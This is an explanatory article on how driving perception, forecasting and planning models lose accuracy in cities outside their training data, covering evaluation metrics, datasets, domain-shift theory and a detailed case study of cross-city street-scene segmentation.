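# How driving perception and trajectory prediction models perform in cities they were not trained on

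## What changes between cities, and how the loss is measured

Self-driving vehicles rely on machine-learning models to find other road users, label the street scene and predict where each vehicle will go next. Engineers train these models on drives recorded in particular places, such as a few districts of Boston, the Las Vegas Strip or the streets around Karlsruhe. A model's accuracy usually falls when it runs in a city that was not in its training data. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The source city is the one that supplied the labelled training data, and the target city is the different city where the model is tested or used.

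The performance loss matters commercially as well as for safety, because a company that had to label a new dataset for every city would expand slowly. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced Waymo's public dataset, calls generalization within and between operating regions "crucial to the overall viability" of the technology. The loss is hard to measure because a lower score can come from different streets, a different laser scanner, different annotation rules, or a target city that would be hard for any model.

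### What the models do

Most driving systems run perception, prediction and planning as separate stages in sequence, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). Some newer designs train all the stages together.

Perception models take their input from lidar and cameras. A lidar is a spinning laser scanner that measures distances, and each sweep produces a point cloud, which is a set of tens of thousands of points in space. Cameras add colour and texture but do not measure distances directly. A 3D object detector takes the point cloud, the images or both, and returns a box for each road user, with a position, a size, a heading and a class such as car or pedestrian. Semantic segmentation assigns a class (road, pavement, building, sky) to every pixel in an image, but does not separate one parked car from the next.

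Online mapping models predict the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a vehicle from its sensors alone. The alternative, as *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) explains, is to use a prebuilt map, which requires precise positioning and constant updates. Online mapping is most useful on streets that nobody has mapped, so performing well in unseen places is close to being the purpose of the task.

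Motion forecasting models predict where other road users will go. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the road layout, the recent movements of one road user and its neighbours, and the state of any traffic signals. It returns several possible future paths, each with a probability. Training data is comparatively easy to obtain because, as Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Argoverse 2*, the correct answer is already in the recording, which shows where everyone went next. In their dataset, a model receives five seconds of observed movement and has to predict the next six.

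The planner comes last in the chain and chooses the vehicle's own path. Learned planners mostly imitate recorded human drivers, while older ones follow hand-written rules or choose the path that scores best on a hand-written formula.

### How researchers score them

Segmentation studies use intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose 100 pixels are pavement and a model marks 100 pixels as pavement, 80 of them correctly. The two sets together cover 120 pixels, so the IoU is 80/120, or 67 per cent. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average across classes, so IoUs of 67 per cent for pavement, 90 for road and 23 for poles give an mIoU of 60 per cent. Rare classes count as much as common ones, so unfamiliar poles in a new city can lower the mIoU even when the model labels nearly every pixel correctly.

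The usual score for detectors is average precision (AP), which ranges from 0 to 100. For example, a detector might return four boxes for a street with four cars. Ranked by the detector's confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are right and the third is a false alarm. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, counting from the top of the ranking. It is 1 at the first car found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the car the detector misses counts as 0. The average of these four values is 0.69, an AP of 69.

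The score then depends on what counts as a correct detection. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) follows the KITTI benchmark and accepts a car only if the predicted and true boxes have an IoU above 0.7. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) uses the distance between box centres on the ground instead, because a small error in the position of a pedestrian or a bicycle can bring the IoU to zero. The two rules can give different results for the same box. If a car is 4 metres long and the detector places a box of the right size 0.8 metres too far forward, the IoU is 3.2/4.8, or 0.67, and the car counts as missed. By centre distance, the same box fails at a limit of 0.5 metres but passes at limits of 1, 2 and 4 metres.

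nuScenes uses those four limits, and its mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all four limits and ten object classes. If a detector's AP for cars is 40, 60, 70 and 70 at the four limits, its average for cars is 60. If its average for pedestrians is 50, its mAP over the two classes is 55. Online-mapping studies also report mAP, matching predicted lines to true ones by distance.

Forecasting errors are measured in metres, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts two paths over three time steps. Path A strays from the true path by 1, 2 and 3 metres, and path B by 2, 4 and 9. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance for the closest path, here 2 metres. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) uses only the end point, which gives 3 metres. Neither metric accounts for the probability the model assigned to each path. Brier-minFDE adds (1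 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability assigned to the closest path, so the score is 3.36 if p is 0.4 and 3.01 if p is 0.9. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within 2 metres of the true end point.

Forecasting scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many paths the model was allowed to predict. In baseline tests by Wilson and colleagues, one model had a minFDE of 7.71 metres with a single path and 2.90 metres with six. Scores also depend on how far ahead the model must predict, which is three seconds in the first Argoverse dataset and six in its successor.

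Planners can be tested in an open or a closed loop. In open-loop testing, researchers compare the planner's output with a recorded human drive, and the car stays on its recorded path whatever the planner proposes. In closed-loop testing, the output steers a real or simulated vehicle, so an early mistake leads to situations that the recording never contained. Karnchanachari and colleagues included both tests in nuPlan, a planning benchmark with scores from 0 to 1. UrbanDriver, a neural network that imitates recorded drivers, scored 0.90 in the open loop and 0.67 in the closed loop with traffic that reacts. A simple rule-based planner, which follows the middle of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, scored 0.30 and 0.76. The simulated traffic follows a similar rule, which Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge may raise the rule-based planner's score. It also means that simulated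 drivers in Pittsburgh and Singapore follow the same formula, so the test leaves out some of the differences between the cities.

The closed-loop score is a weighted average multiplied by a factor for each of four conditions. The average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). The conditions are having no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, making progress and respecting the direction of traffic. A planner that meets all four conditions and is perfect except for covering half the expected distance scores (5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2)/16, or 0.84, but an at-fault collision can reduce that to zero.

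### The datasets and their cities

Six collections supply most of the evidence on detection, mapping, forecasting and planning.

| Dataset | Cities | Contents | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 14,999 camera images with lidar scans | One, 64 beams |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | One, 32 beams |
| Argoverse 1 | Miami, Pittsburgh | 113 labelled drives; 324,557 forecasting sequences of 5 seconds | Two, 32 beams each |
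| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington D.C. | 1,000 labelled drives; 250,000 forecasting scenarios of 11 seconds | Two, 32 beams each |
| Waymo Open | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | Five, one of them on the roof |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 1,282 hours of driving, 128 of them with sensor data | Several, on the roof and sides |

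Waymo also publishes a forecasting dataset that covers six cities. Segmentation researchers rely on image collections without lidar, especially Cityscapes, which has 25,000 images from 50 cities.

A result reported for a city applies to only some of its streets. In nuScenes, "Boston" means the Seaport and South Boston, and the whole dataset covers about 5 square kilometres across two cities. Much of the Las Vegas driving in nuPlan runs between hotels and casinos, because those were the typical routes of the company's robotaxis.

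### Sources of difference

Between one dataset's city and another's, at least eight things can change:

- Streets look different. Caesar and colleagues stress the contrast between Boston and Singapore in vegetation, buildings and road markings, all of which alter the images that a camera model receives.
- Roads follow other layouts. Manas and colleagues describe grid-like roads in the Boston recordings and curved intersections in those from Singapore. The contrast can be slight: Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Argoverse*, measured an average lane width of 3.84 metres in Miami and 3.97 in Pittsburgh.
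- Traffic keeps to the other side, left in Singapore and right in Boston. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner on Las Vegas alone, and its open-loop score went from 0.91 there to 0.28 in Singapore, which they put down to left-hand traffic. But the same planner managed only 0.41 in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right, so the side of the road cannot be the whole explanation.
- Road users differ in size and in kind. The average labelled car is 3.89 metres long in KITTI and 4.80 in Waymo's data, and motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit.
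- Drivers have local habits. They double-park in Boston, observe their own customs of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh and crowd the casino pick-up points in Las Vegas.
- Weather and light vary. KITTI contains only clear days, whereas rain accounts for 19.4 per cent of the labelled frames in nuScenes and night for 11.6 per cent.
- Annotators work to different rules. A Ford F-Series pick-up is a car in Argoverse and sometimes a truck in nuScenes, and Waymo's labels put vehicles of every kind into one class.
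- Sensors return different amounts of data. The paired lidars of Argoverse 1 produce about 107,000 points per sweep, the single lidar of nuScenes about 35,000.

Labelling rules and sensors depend on the organisation that made the recording rather than on the city, so they would change if a second company drove the same street on the same afternoon. The weather in a dataset depends partly on the city's climate and partly on which days the organisation recorded. Learning theory formally classifies such differences by whether the inputs or the correct answers change.

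### Separating the place from the recording

Training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another changes all eight at once. This is the main confound in the field, and careful preparation removes only part of it. Before comparing five datasets, Wang and colleagues converted them all to one format and regrouped the object classes to match KITTI's. KITTI rates cars as easy or hard partly by their height in pixels, which depends on the camera, so the team replaced pixel height with distance in metres.

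Large differences remained after the conversion. Cars in Waymo's data had on average ten times as many lidar points as cars in nuScenes. A classifier the team trained to identify the dataset from a single car's lidar points was almost always right. That result shows only that the recordings differ, and many of the differences the classifier picked up might not affect a detector. Still, a drop in AP between two datasets combines the effects of place, hardware and labels, which can't be separated using the drop alone.

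Comparing cities within one dataset keeps the hardware and labelling nearly fixed. The nuScenes team drove two Renault Zoe cars with identical sensor layouts in Boston and Singapore, and annotated the data from both cities under one scheme. Manas and colleagues trained forecasters on each city's data and tested them in both cities. For one baseline model, the single-path minADE in Singapore was 4.43 metres after training there and 4.82 metres after training in Boston. In Boston, it was 4.50 metres after training there and 5.36 metres after training in Singapore. These gaps of 0.39 and 0.86 metres cannot be due to a change of lidar or labelling scheme.

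Even so, the comparison is not fully controlled. Manas and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the scenes come from Boston, so the model trained in Singapore had less data to learn from, which may explain some of its larger loss. The cleaner comparison is also narrower, covering only a few districts in each of the two cities.

The choice of test streets within a dataset also matters. A geographically disjoint split takes its training and test data from different places. Chang and colleagues made one for Argoverse 1 forecasting by setting aside about an eighth of each city for validation and a quarter for testing. This split measures performance on new streets in cities the model was trained on. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* calls this "near extrapolation" and calls testing in separate cities "far extrapolation". It also found that most test samples in the standard nuScenes split lie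 within 5 metres of a training sample.

### Test protocols

Studies also differ in how much data from the target city the model gets before the test. The strictest protocol is zero-shot transfer, in which the model is tested in the target city without any training or adjustment on data from there. This corresponds to a vehicle's first day in a new city. Domain generalization uses the same test, but the training is changed to try to improve performance in unseen places. For example, methods may alter the training images artificially or use data from several source cities, but they use none from the target city.

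Adaptation methods use some information from the target city. With labels, annotators mark up a small amount of target data and engineers continue training the model on it. Wang and colleagues did this with as few as 10 scenes. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses only unlabelled recordings from the target city, which are far cheaper because a car only has to drive around to collect them. A common approach is to train on pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions on unlabelled data, reused as training labels. The risk is that the model can learn from its own confident mistakes. Some methods fall in between, such as one that receives no target labels but does receive the average size of the local cars.

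Test-time adaptation updates the model on incoming data while it is in use, so it needs no data collected in the city beforehand. But the model must process each frame as it arrives, and any update that makes it worse takes effect while the car is on the road.

Comparisons between methods are fair only when each method is allowed the same data from the target city, because improving to a given score with 10 labelled scenes is a different achievement from doing so with none.

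### The share of the gap closed

Subtracting a model's score in the target city from its score at home can badly understate the loss. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes and tested it on a dataset that Lyft recorded around Palo Alto. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, its 3D AP was 38.1 on nuScenes and 38.2 on Lyft's data. But the same detector design scored 87.3 on Lyft's data when it was trained there, so the detector trained on nuScenes fell 49 points short. This shortfall did not show up in the comparison with the home score because the sparse lidar of nuScenes had kept that score low.

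The choice of metric affects the result just as much. The transferred detector scored 89.0 and the local one 90.2 on a bird's-eye-view metric, which ignores height.

Cities also differ in difficulty. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents a planner that uses models of driver behaviour fitted to each city, yet it scored above 97 per cent in Las Vegas and only 92 per cent in Pittsburgh. If a planner trained in another city scores five points lower in Pittsburgh, the whole drop might therefore be due to Pittsburgh being harder to drive in.

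The remedy is a target-trained reference: the same model trained on labelled data from the target city, which shows what was attainable there. With it, a study can state how much of the loss a method recovers:

share of the gap closed = (adapted score − unadapted score) / (target-trained reference score − unadapted score)

In an invented example, a detector trained in city A scores an AP of 40 in city B, while the same detector trained on B's own labels scores 70. An adaptation method that uses only unlabelled recordings from B raises the first detector's score from 40 to 55. It recovers 15 of the 30 points, so the share of the gap closed is 50 per cent. A method that lowered the score to 34 would have a share of minus 20 per cent. The formula also works for errors in metres, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. If adaptation reduces an error from 5.0 metres to 4.6,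 and a model trained on B's labels has an error of 4.2, the share is again 50 per cent.

The ratio should be reported with the scores used to calculate it. If the unadapted score is 68 and the reference is 70, a method that gains one point closes half the gap, but repeating the experiment with another random seed might erase that gain. The reference score can also be low because the target-trained model had few labelled scenes to learn from. A method that started from a large source dataset can then exceed 100 per cent without being especially good.

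## What learning theory says about moving to a new city

Learning theory represents a city as a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). The input x might be a camera image or a few seconds of tracked movement, and y is the correct answer, such as a class label or a path. Training fits a model to the source city's distribution, P_S(x, y), but the target city has a different one, P_T(x, y). Either distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes, and that determines whether labels from the source city are still correct in the target city.

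### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Singapore's trees and buildings look different from Boston's, but any given image of a tree would get the same label in both cities. A model trained in Boston fails in Singapore because it has seen few images like the new ones, even though the labels it learned from are still correct.

In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Motorcycles are far more common in Miami than in Detroit, for example, but look much the same in both. The frequencies matter when an image is ambiguous. Suppose that 80 per cent of motorcycles and 10 per cent of bicycles appear as the same blurred outline at a distance. In a city with one motorcycle for every nine bicycles, 8 motorcycles and 9 bicycles out of every 100 two-wheelers will appear this way,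 so "bicycle" is the better guess. In a city with equal numbers of each, 40 motorcycles and 5 bicycles will, and the same guess is wrong 89 per cent of the time.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. On an empty two-way road without markings, a car should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, so the correct path differs even when the view is the same. Different labelling rules, such as those for pick-up trucks, can have the same effect. More data from the source city cannot help here, because its labels are wrong for the target city.

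A difference in traffic side counts as concept shift only if the views in the two cities are the same. If the image also shows road signs or parked cars, these may indicate which side traffic keeps to, and a single rule could then cover both cities. But a model trained only in Boston can fit its training data without learning that rule.

Unlabelled recordings from the new city are not always enough to guarantee low error there either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that two target domains may require different decision rules, in which case no learner with only source labels can guarantee low error on both. The book also describes a recent response, testable learning, in which the learner may reject the target data instead of returning a model. A driving company could likewise keep a model out of a city until it has labels from there.

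### A limit on the error in the target city

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit on how badly a model can do after such a move. It applies to yes-or-no classification, for example deciding whether an image patch contains a pedestrian. For every model h in a class of models H:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the source and target cities. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the inputs from the two cities differ in ways that can affect the predictions of models in H. For any two models in H, the rate at which their predictions differ may change from one city to the other. Half the divergence is the largest such change for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error across the two cities that a single model in H can achieve.

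Suppose a pedestrian classifier is wrong on 4 per cent of patches in the source city. The rate at which any two models disagree changes by at most 10 percentage points between the source and target cities. The model with the lowest combined error across the two cities is wrong on 2 per cent of patches in the source city and 3 per cent in the target city, so λ is 5 per cent. The classifier's error rate in the target city is then at most 4 + 10 + 5, or 19 per cent, though it might be far lower.

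The bound follows from three inequalities. A model's error in the target city is at most the best joint model's error there plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate in the source city plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate in the source city is at most the sum of their error rates there.

Engineers can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a classifier to tell which city an input came from. If the best classifier is wrong on a share e of an equal mixture of inputs from the two cities, half the divergence is 1 − 2e, which ranges from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Wang and colleagues' dataset classifier was almost always right, which implies a value near 1 for any class of detectors flexible enough to respond to the same differences. The bound then allows an error of up to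 100 per cent.

The bound also includes a margin for sampling error, which depends on the VC dimension of H. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled images from each city, the margin exceeds 20, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore too loose to predict a detector's error in Pittsburgh, though it is useful for reasoning about what can go wrong.

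The bound accounts for covariate shift through the divergence and for concept shift through λ, because no single model can be right in both cities if the same input has different correct answers in each. λ can also be large because the models in H are too simple to fit both cities. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that nobody can compute λ in practice without labels from the target domain.

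### When matching the features fails

Many adaptation methods are designed to reduce the divergence, because it can be estimated from unlabelled recordings and λ cannot. They convert the inputs into features that look alike in both cities, often by training against a second network that learns to tell the cities apart. They also keep the source error low and assume that λ stays small.

For example, a model that predicts whether a turning car will cross oncoming traffic can fail when it is moved between Boston and Singapore. Its inputs are the direction of the turn and the style of the road signs, which differs between the two cities. Cars cross oncoming traffic when they turn left in Boston and when they turn right in Singapore. In this example, left and right turns are equally common in each city.

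| Features | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn and signs | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Turn only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that uses both turn direction and signs can apply one rule that is correct in both cities: left turns cross oncoming traffic where the signs are Boston's, and right turns do where the signs are Singapore's. But the signs also identify the city perfectly, so the divergence is at its maximum. A method that matches the features drops the signs, which reduces the divergence to zero. Any rule based on turn direction alone is then wrong about each direction in exactly one city. Its error rates in the two cities therefore always add up to 100 per cent, so a model that is perfect in Boston is wrong about every turn in Singapore. Matching has moved the whole penalty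 from the divergence, which engineers can estimate, to the combined error, which they cannot.

The example follows a proof in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) that uses points on a line. Source points lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Target points lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that labels only the points between −½ and 1½ as positive is correct on both sets, so λ is 0. Shifting both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1 aligns them exactly but raises λ to 1.

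Matching feature distributions can also fail under label shift, when label frequencies differ between cities. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a lower bound on the joint error in this case, and closer matching makes that error worse. Suppose motorcycles make up 0.2 per cent of road users in one city and 3 per cent in another. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, the model must predict motorcycles equally often in both. If it predicts them at the first city's rate, it misses at least 14 of every 15 motorcycles in the second.

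More recent experiments support the warning. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation methods on image sets with misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. Most existing methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than plain training on the source data. According to the paper, feature matching often aligns the misleading cue instead of the object, and wrong pseudo-labels spread errors in a similar way. These test sets make such cues unusually strong, so the results show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens between cities.

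In street-scene labelling, a pavement has the same label in both cities, so λ may well be small and matching has a reasonable chance of working. Matching is riskier in forecasting and planning, where the features that distinguish the cities can also determine the correct answer.

### Plain training is hard to beat

Domain generalization methods rely on what several source cities have in common. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether eight such methods improve on plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. They used seven image classification datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. In each test, they hid one domain and trained on the rest. Every method got the same network designs and image augmentation, and 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times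 and trained 45,900 networks.

Plain training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy on the hidden domains, and the specialised methods ranged from 65.5 to 67.2. These figures are for models chosen by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. With two other ways of choosing models, no method beat plain training by more than one point on average.

The way researchers chose between trained models could affect the score more than the training method did. Of the seven datasets, Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, is the closest to a change of city. Plain training scored 47.2 per cent on it, and the best specialised method scored 49.3. When researchers used labelled images from the hidden location to choose the plainly trained model, its score rose to 52.7. On a set of coloured digits, where the link between image and label changes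 across domains, a method called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2 per cent and plain training 58.5 when researchers chose the models using labels from the hidden domain. Without those labels, both scored about 52. A few labelled scenes from a new city may therefore be valuable even if engineers use them only to choose between models.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that better methods are impossible. None of their datasets involves driving, though they name "self-driving cars in different cities" as a more realistic test. Later papers mostly accept the result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that similar patterns appeared on WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the finding as motivation for a comparable test with several kinds of input. However, *Robust and Efficient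 Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that ensembles, which combine several models, often bring substantial gains where other methods do not.

Foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of web data before being adapted to a particular task, have changed the problem more. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from learning general features from the source data to preserving those already in a pretrained model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that forcing such a model to ignore differences between domains can erase useful features, and that the pretraining data often includes material from the test domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) had raised the second problem about pretrained weights in general. For example, a model's web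 pretraining data may include photographs of Singapore even if all its labelled driving data comes from Boston.

### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

If plain training is competitive, a company might choose the model that scores best in the source city. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined when that works. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They stretched both axes near 0 and 100 per cent with the probit function, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With this scaling, the models fell close to a straight line on many datasets, whatever their design, training time or amount of training data.

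The line usually lay well below the line of equal accuracy, so a drop could be large and still predictable. Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not explain why the drop is predictable, because it only limits how large the drop can be. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. If a move brings the centres of the clouds 30 per cent closer together and leaves their spread unchanged, the line has a slope of 0.7. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy at home then gets about 88 per cent after the move, and one with 99 per cent gets about 95 per cent.

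How well the line fit depended on the kind of shift. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.98 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras at new locations, it was 0.88 among pretrained models and 0.54 among models trained from scratch. For tissue slides from a new hospital, there was no useful line. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar hospitals scored between about 50 per cent, which is chance, and 95 per cent on the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in staining and imaging, so accuracy in familiar cities may be a poor guide when a move changes the sensor as well as the city.

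In *CNS-Bench* (2025), image classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary images were also more accurate on altered ones, and larger models lost less accuracy on the altered images. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports that poorly curated training data can make predictions based on this trend spurious. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. They failed when groups in the data had strong misleading correlations. An estimate of a model's accuracy in a new city is therefore least reliable when the model depends on a local cue.

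Even a good trend across thousands of models is little help in comparing two whose home scores are nearly equal. In the turning-car example, one model uses the road signs and the other ignores them, yet both are perfect in Boston. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Underspecification makes the results of identically trained models vary, whereas the usual explanation for failure, a mismatch between training data and use, would lead them to fail in the same way.

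To measure the scatter, they trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

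D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease, again varying only the seed. The copies' scores varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type. A cross-city result from a single training run may therefore reflect the seed as well as the method, and repeating the run with several seeds shows how much the result varies with the seed.

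## Labelling street scenes in unseen cities, from 2017

*No More Discrimination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) was the first study of semantic segmentation across cities. It tested a network trained on Cityscapes, whose images come from German cities, on pictures of Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei without any adjustment. The network's mIoU was 64.6 per cent on Cityscapes images from Frankfurt, but only 38.2 in Rome, 38.5 in Rio, 39.2 in Tokyo and 35.1 in Taipei. The study reports the drop as "25-30%", which must mean percentage points, since the loss was 39 to 46 per cent of the Frankfurt score.

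Even the loss in points may be too low, because the four cities have labels for 13 classes, while Cityscapes is normally scored on 19. *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (Tsai, Hung and colleagues, 2018) lists an earlier method's home scores as 64.6 on the 19 classes and 73.8 on the 13, and also gives 73.8 for Chen and colleagues' network. If the Frankfurt score of 64.6 is also an average over 19 classes, the loss on the same 13 classes is 35 to 39 points.

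Chen and colleagues blamed the loss on differences in how cities look, such as Taipei's shop signs and scooters. Their scores don't fit the trend they thought they saw, that the loss grew with distance from Frankfurt. Rome is by far the nearest of the four cities, yet the network did slightly better in Rio and Tokyo. Tokyo had the highest score although its traffic keeps left, which makes sense because the side of the road doesn't change a pixel's correct label.

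The camera may account for part of the loss. The Cityscapes team recorded its images from its own car, whereas the images of the other four cities come from Google Street View. The four scores are within about 4 points of each other and at least 25 below the home score, as one would expect if much of the loss had a common cause. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the camera from that of the cities themselves.

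### The Cross-City dataset

For each city, Chen and colleagues downloaded 1,600 pairs of Street View images from randomly chosen locations, with each pair showing the same place at different times. Fifteen people labelled 100 images per city for testing, using 13 of the Cityscapes classes: road, pavement, building, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, sky, person, rider, car, bus, motorcycle and bicycle. The remaining images are unlabelled and are used for unsupervised domain adaptation. Labels are scarce because labelling is slow, taking an average of 90 minutes per image for Cityscapes.

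### Adversarial alignment, step by step

The method starts from the network trained on Cityscapes and splits it into two parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a coarse grid of cells, each described by a long list of numbers, and a label predictor turns those features into classes. Training then minimises three losses together:

L = L_task + λ_G L_G + λ_class L_class

L_task is the ordinary labelling error on Cityscapes, and minimising it keeps the network able to do its original task. L_G measures how much the features of the two places differ overall, and L_class measures the difference within each class. During training, the weight λ_G rises gradually from 0 to 0.1, and λ_class from 0 to 0.5.

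**Global alignment.** A second network, the domain discriminator, receives the features of one cell and estimates the probability p that the cell comes from Cityscapes. Its loss is low when p is near 1 for Cityscapes cells and near 0 for cells from the new city:

L_D = −Σ log p(source cell) − Σ log(1 − p(target cell))

The feature extractor has the same loss with the two cities swapped, so its loss is low when the discriminator is wrong. If the discriminator gives a cell from Rome a probability p of 0.1 of being from Frankfurt, that cell adds 0.11 to the discriminator's loss and 2.30 to the extractor's. Training alternates between the two networks. As the extractor's loss falls, features from Rome and Frankfurt become harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues used two separate losses because a single shared loss gives the extractor almost no signal once the discriminator has become good.

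**Class-wise alignment.** Overall matching ignores class, so it could bring Rome's buildings closer to Frankfurt's trees. An earlier method handled classes by assuming that each makes up a similar share of the scene in every city, which fails for motorcycles in Taipei. Chen and colleagues instead trained one discriminator per class. This requires assigning cells to classes, but the new city has no labels, so the method uses soft pseudo-labels, which are the network's own class probabilities averaged over the pixels in each cell. A cell that is 70 per cent building and 30 per cent vegetation counts mainly towards the building discriminator and partly towards the vegetation one. The method then rescales the weights so that a class with few cells counts as much as a class with many.

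**Static-object priors.** The image pairs help correct the pseudo-labels. If a patch looks the same in two pictures taken at different times, it probably shows something that does not move. One algorithm finds matching pixels in the two pictures, and another divides each picture into small regions that follow the edges of objects. A region with more than three matched pixels counts as static. The method then sets the probability of every movable class there to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. For example, if a pixel in a static region has probabilities of 0.4 for building, 0.2 for traffic sign, 0.3 for bus and 0.1 for car, building rises to 0.67 and traffic sign to 0.33.

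### What alignment gained

The table gives the IoU of each class before and after the full method.

| Class | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 77.7 → 79.5 | 69.0 → 74.2 | 81.2 → 83.4 | 77.2 → 78.6 |
| Pavement | 21.9 → 29.3 | 31.8 → 43.9 | 26.7 → 35.4 | 20.9 → 28.6 |
| Building | 83.5 → 84.5 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 71.7 → 72.8 | 76.0 → 80.0 |
| Traffic light | 0.1 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 2.4 | 8.7 → 12.3 | 5.9 → 13.1 |
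| Traffic sign | 10.7 → 22.2 | 3.7 → 7.5 | 5.6 → 12.7 | 4.3 → 7.6 |
| Vegetation | 78.9 → 80.6 | 71.8 → 77.8 | 73.2 → 77.4 | 60.3 → 68.2 |
| Sky | 88.1 → 82.8 | 80.8 → 69.5 | 75.7 → 64.3 | 81.4 → 82.1 |
| Person | 21.6 → 29.5 | 38.2 → 39.3 | 39.3 → 42.7 | 10.9 → 16.8 |
| Rider | 10.0 → 13.0 | 8.0 → 10.3 | 14.9 → 21.5 | 11.0 → 9.4 |
| Car | 67.2 → 71.7 | 61.2 → 67.9 | 57.6 → 64.1 | 54.9 → 60.4 |
| Bus | 30.4 → 37.5 | 38.9 → 41.2 | 19.0 → 20.8 | 32.6 → 34.0 |
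| Motorcycle | 6.1 → 25.9 | 11.5 → 27.9 | 1.6 → 8.9 | 15.3 → 26.5 |
| Bicycle | 0.6 → 1.0 | 3.4 → 10.9 | 33.8 → 40.3 | 5.2 → 9.9 |
| **mIoU** | 38.2 → 42.9 | 38.5 → 42.5 | 39.2 → 42.8 | 35.1 → 39.6 |
| **Target-trained reference** | 43.8 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 46.4 |

The average gain in mIoU was 4.2 points, with 2.6 from global alignment, 0.9 from class-wise alignment and about 0.7 from the static-object priors. Scores for motorcycles and pavements improved most, and in Rio those two classes account for more than half of the gain. Scores for sky fell in three of the four cities, by 11 points in both Rio and Tokyo, mostly at the global alignment step.

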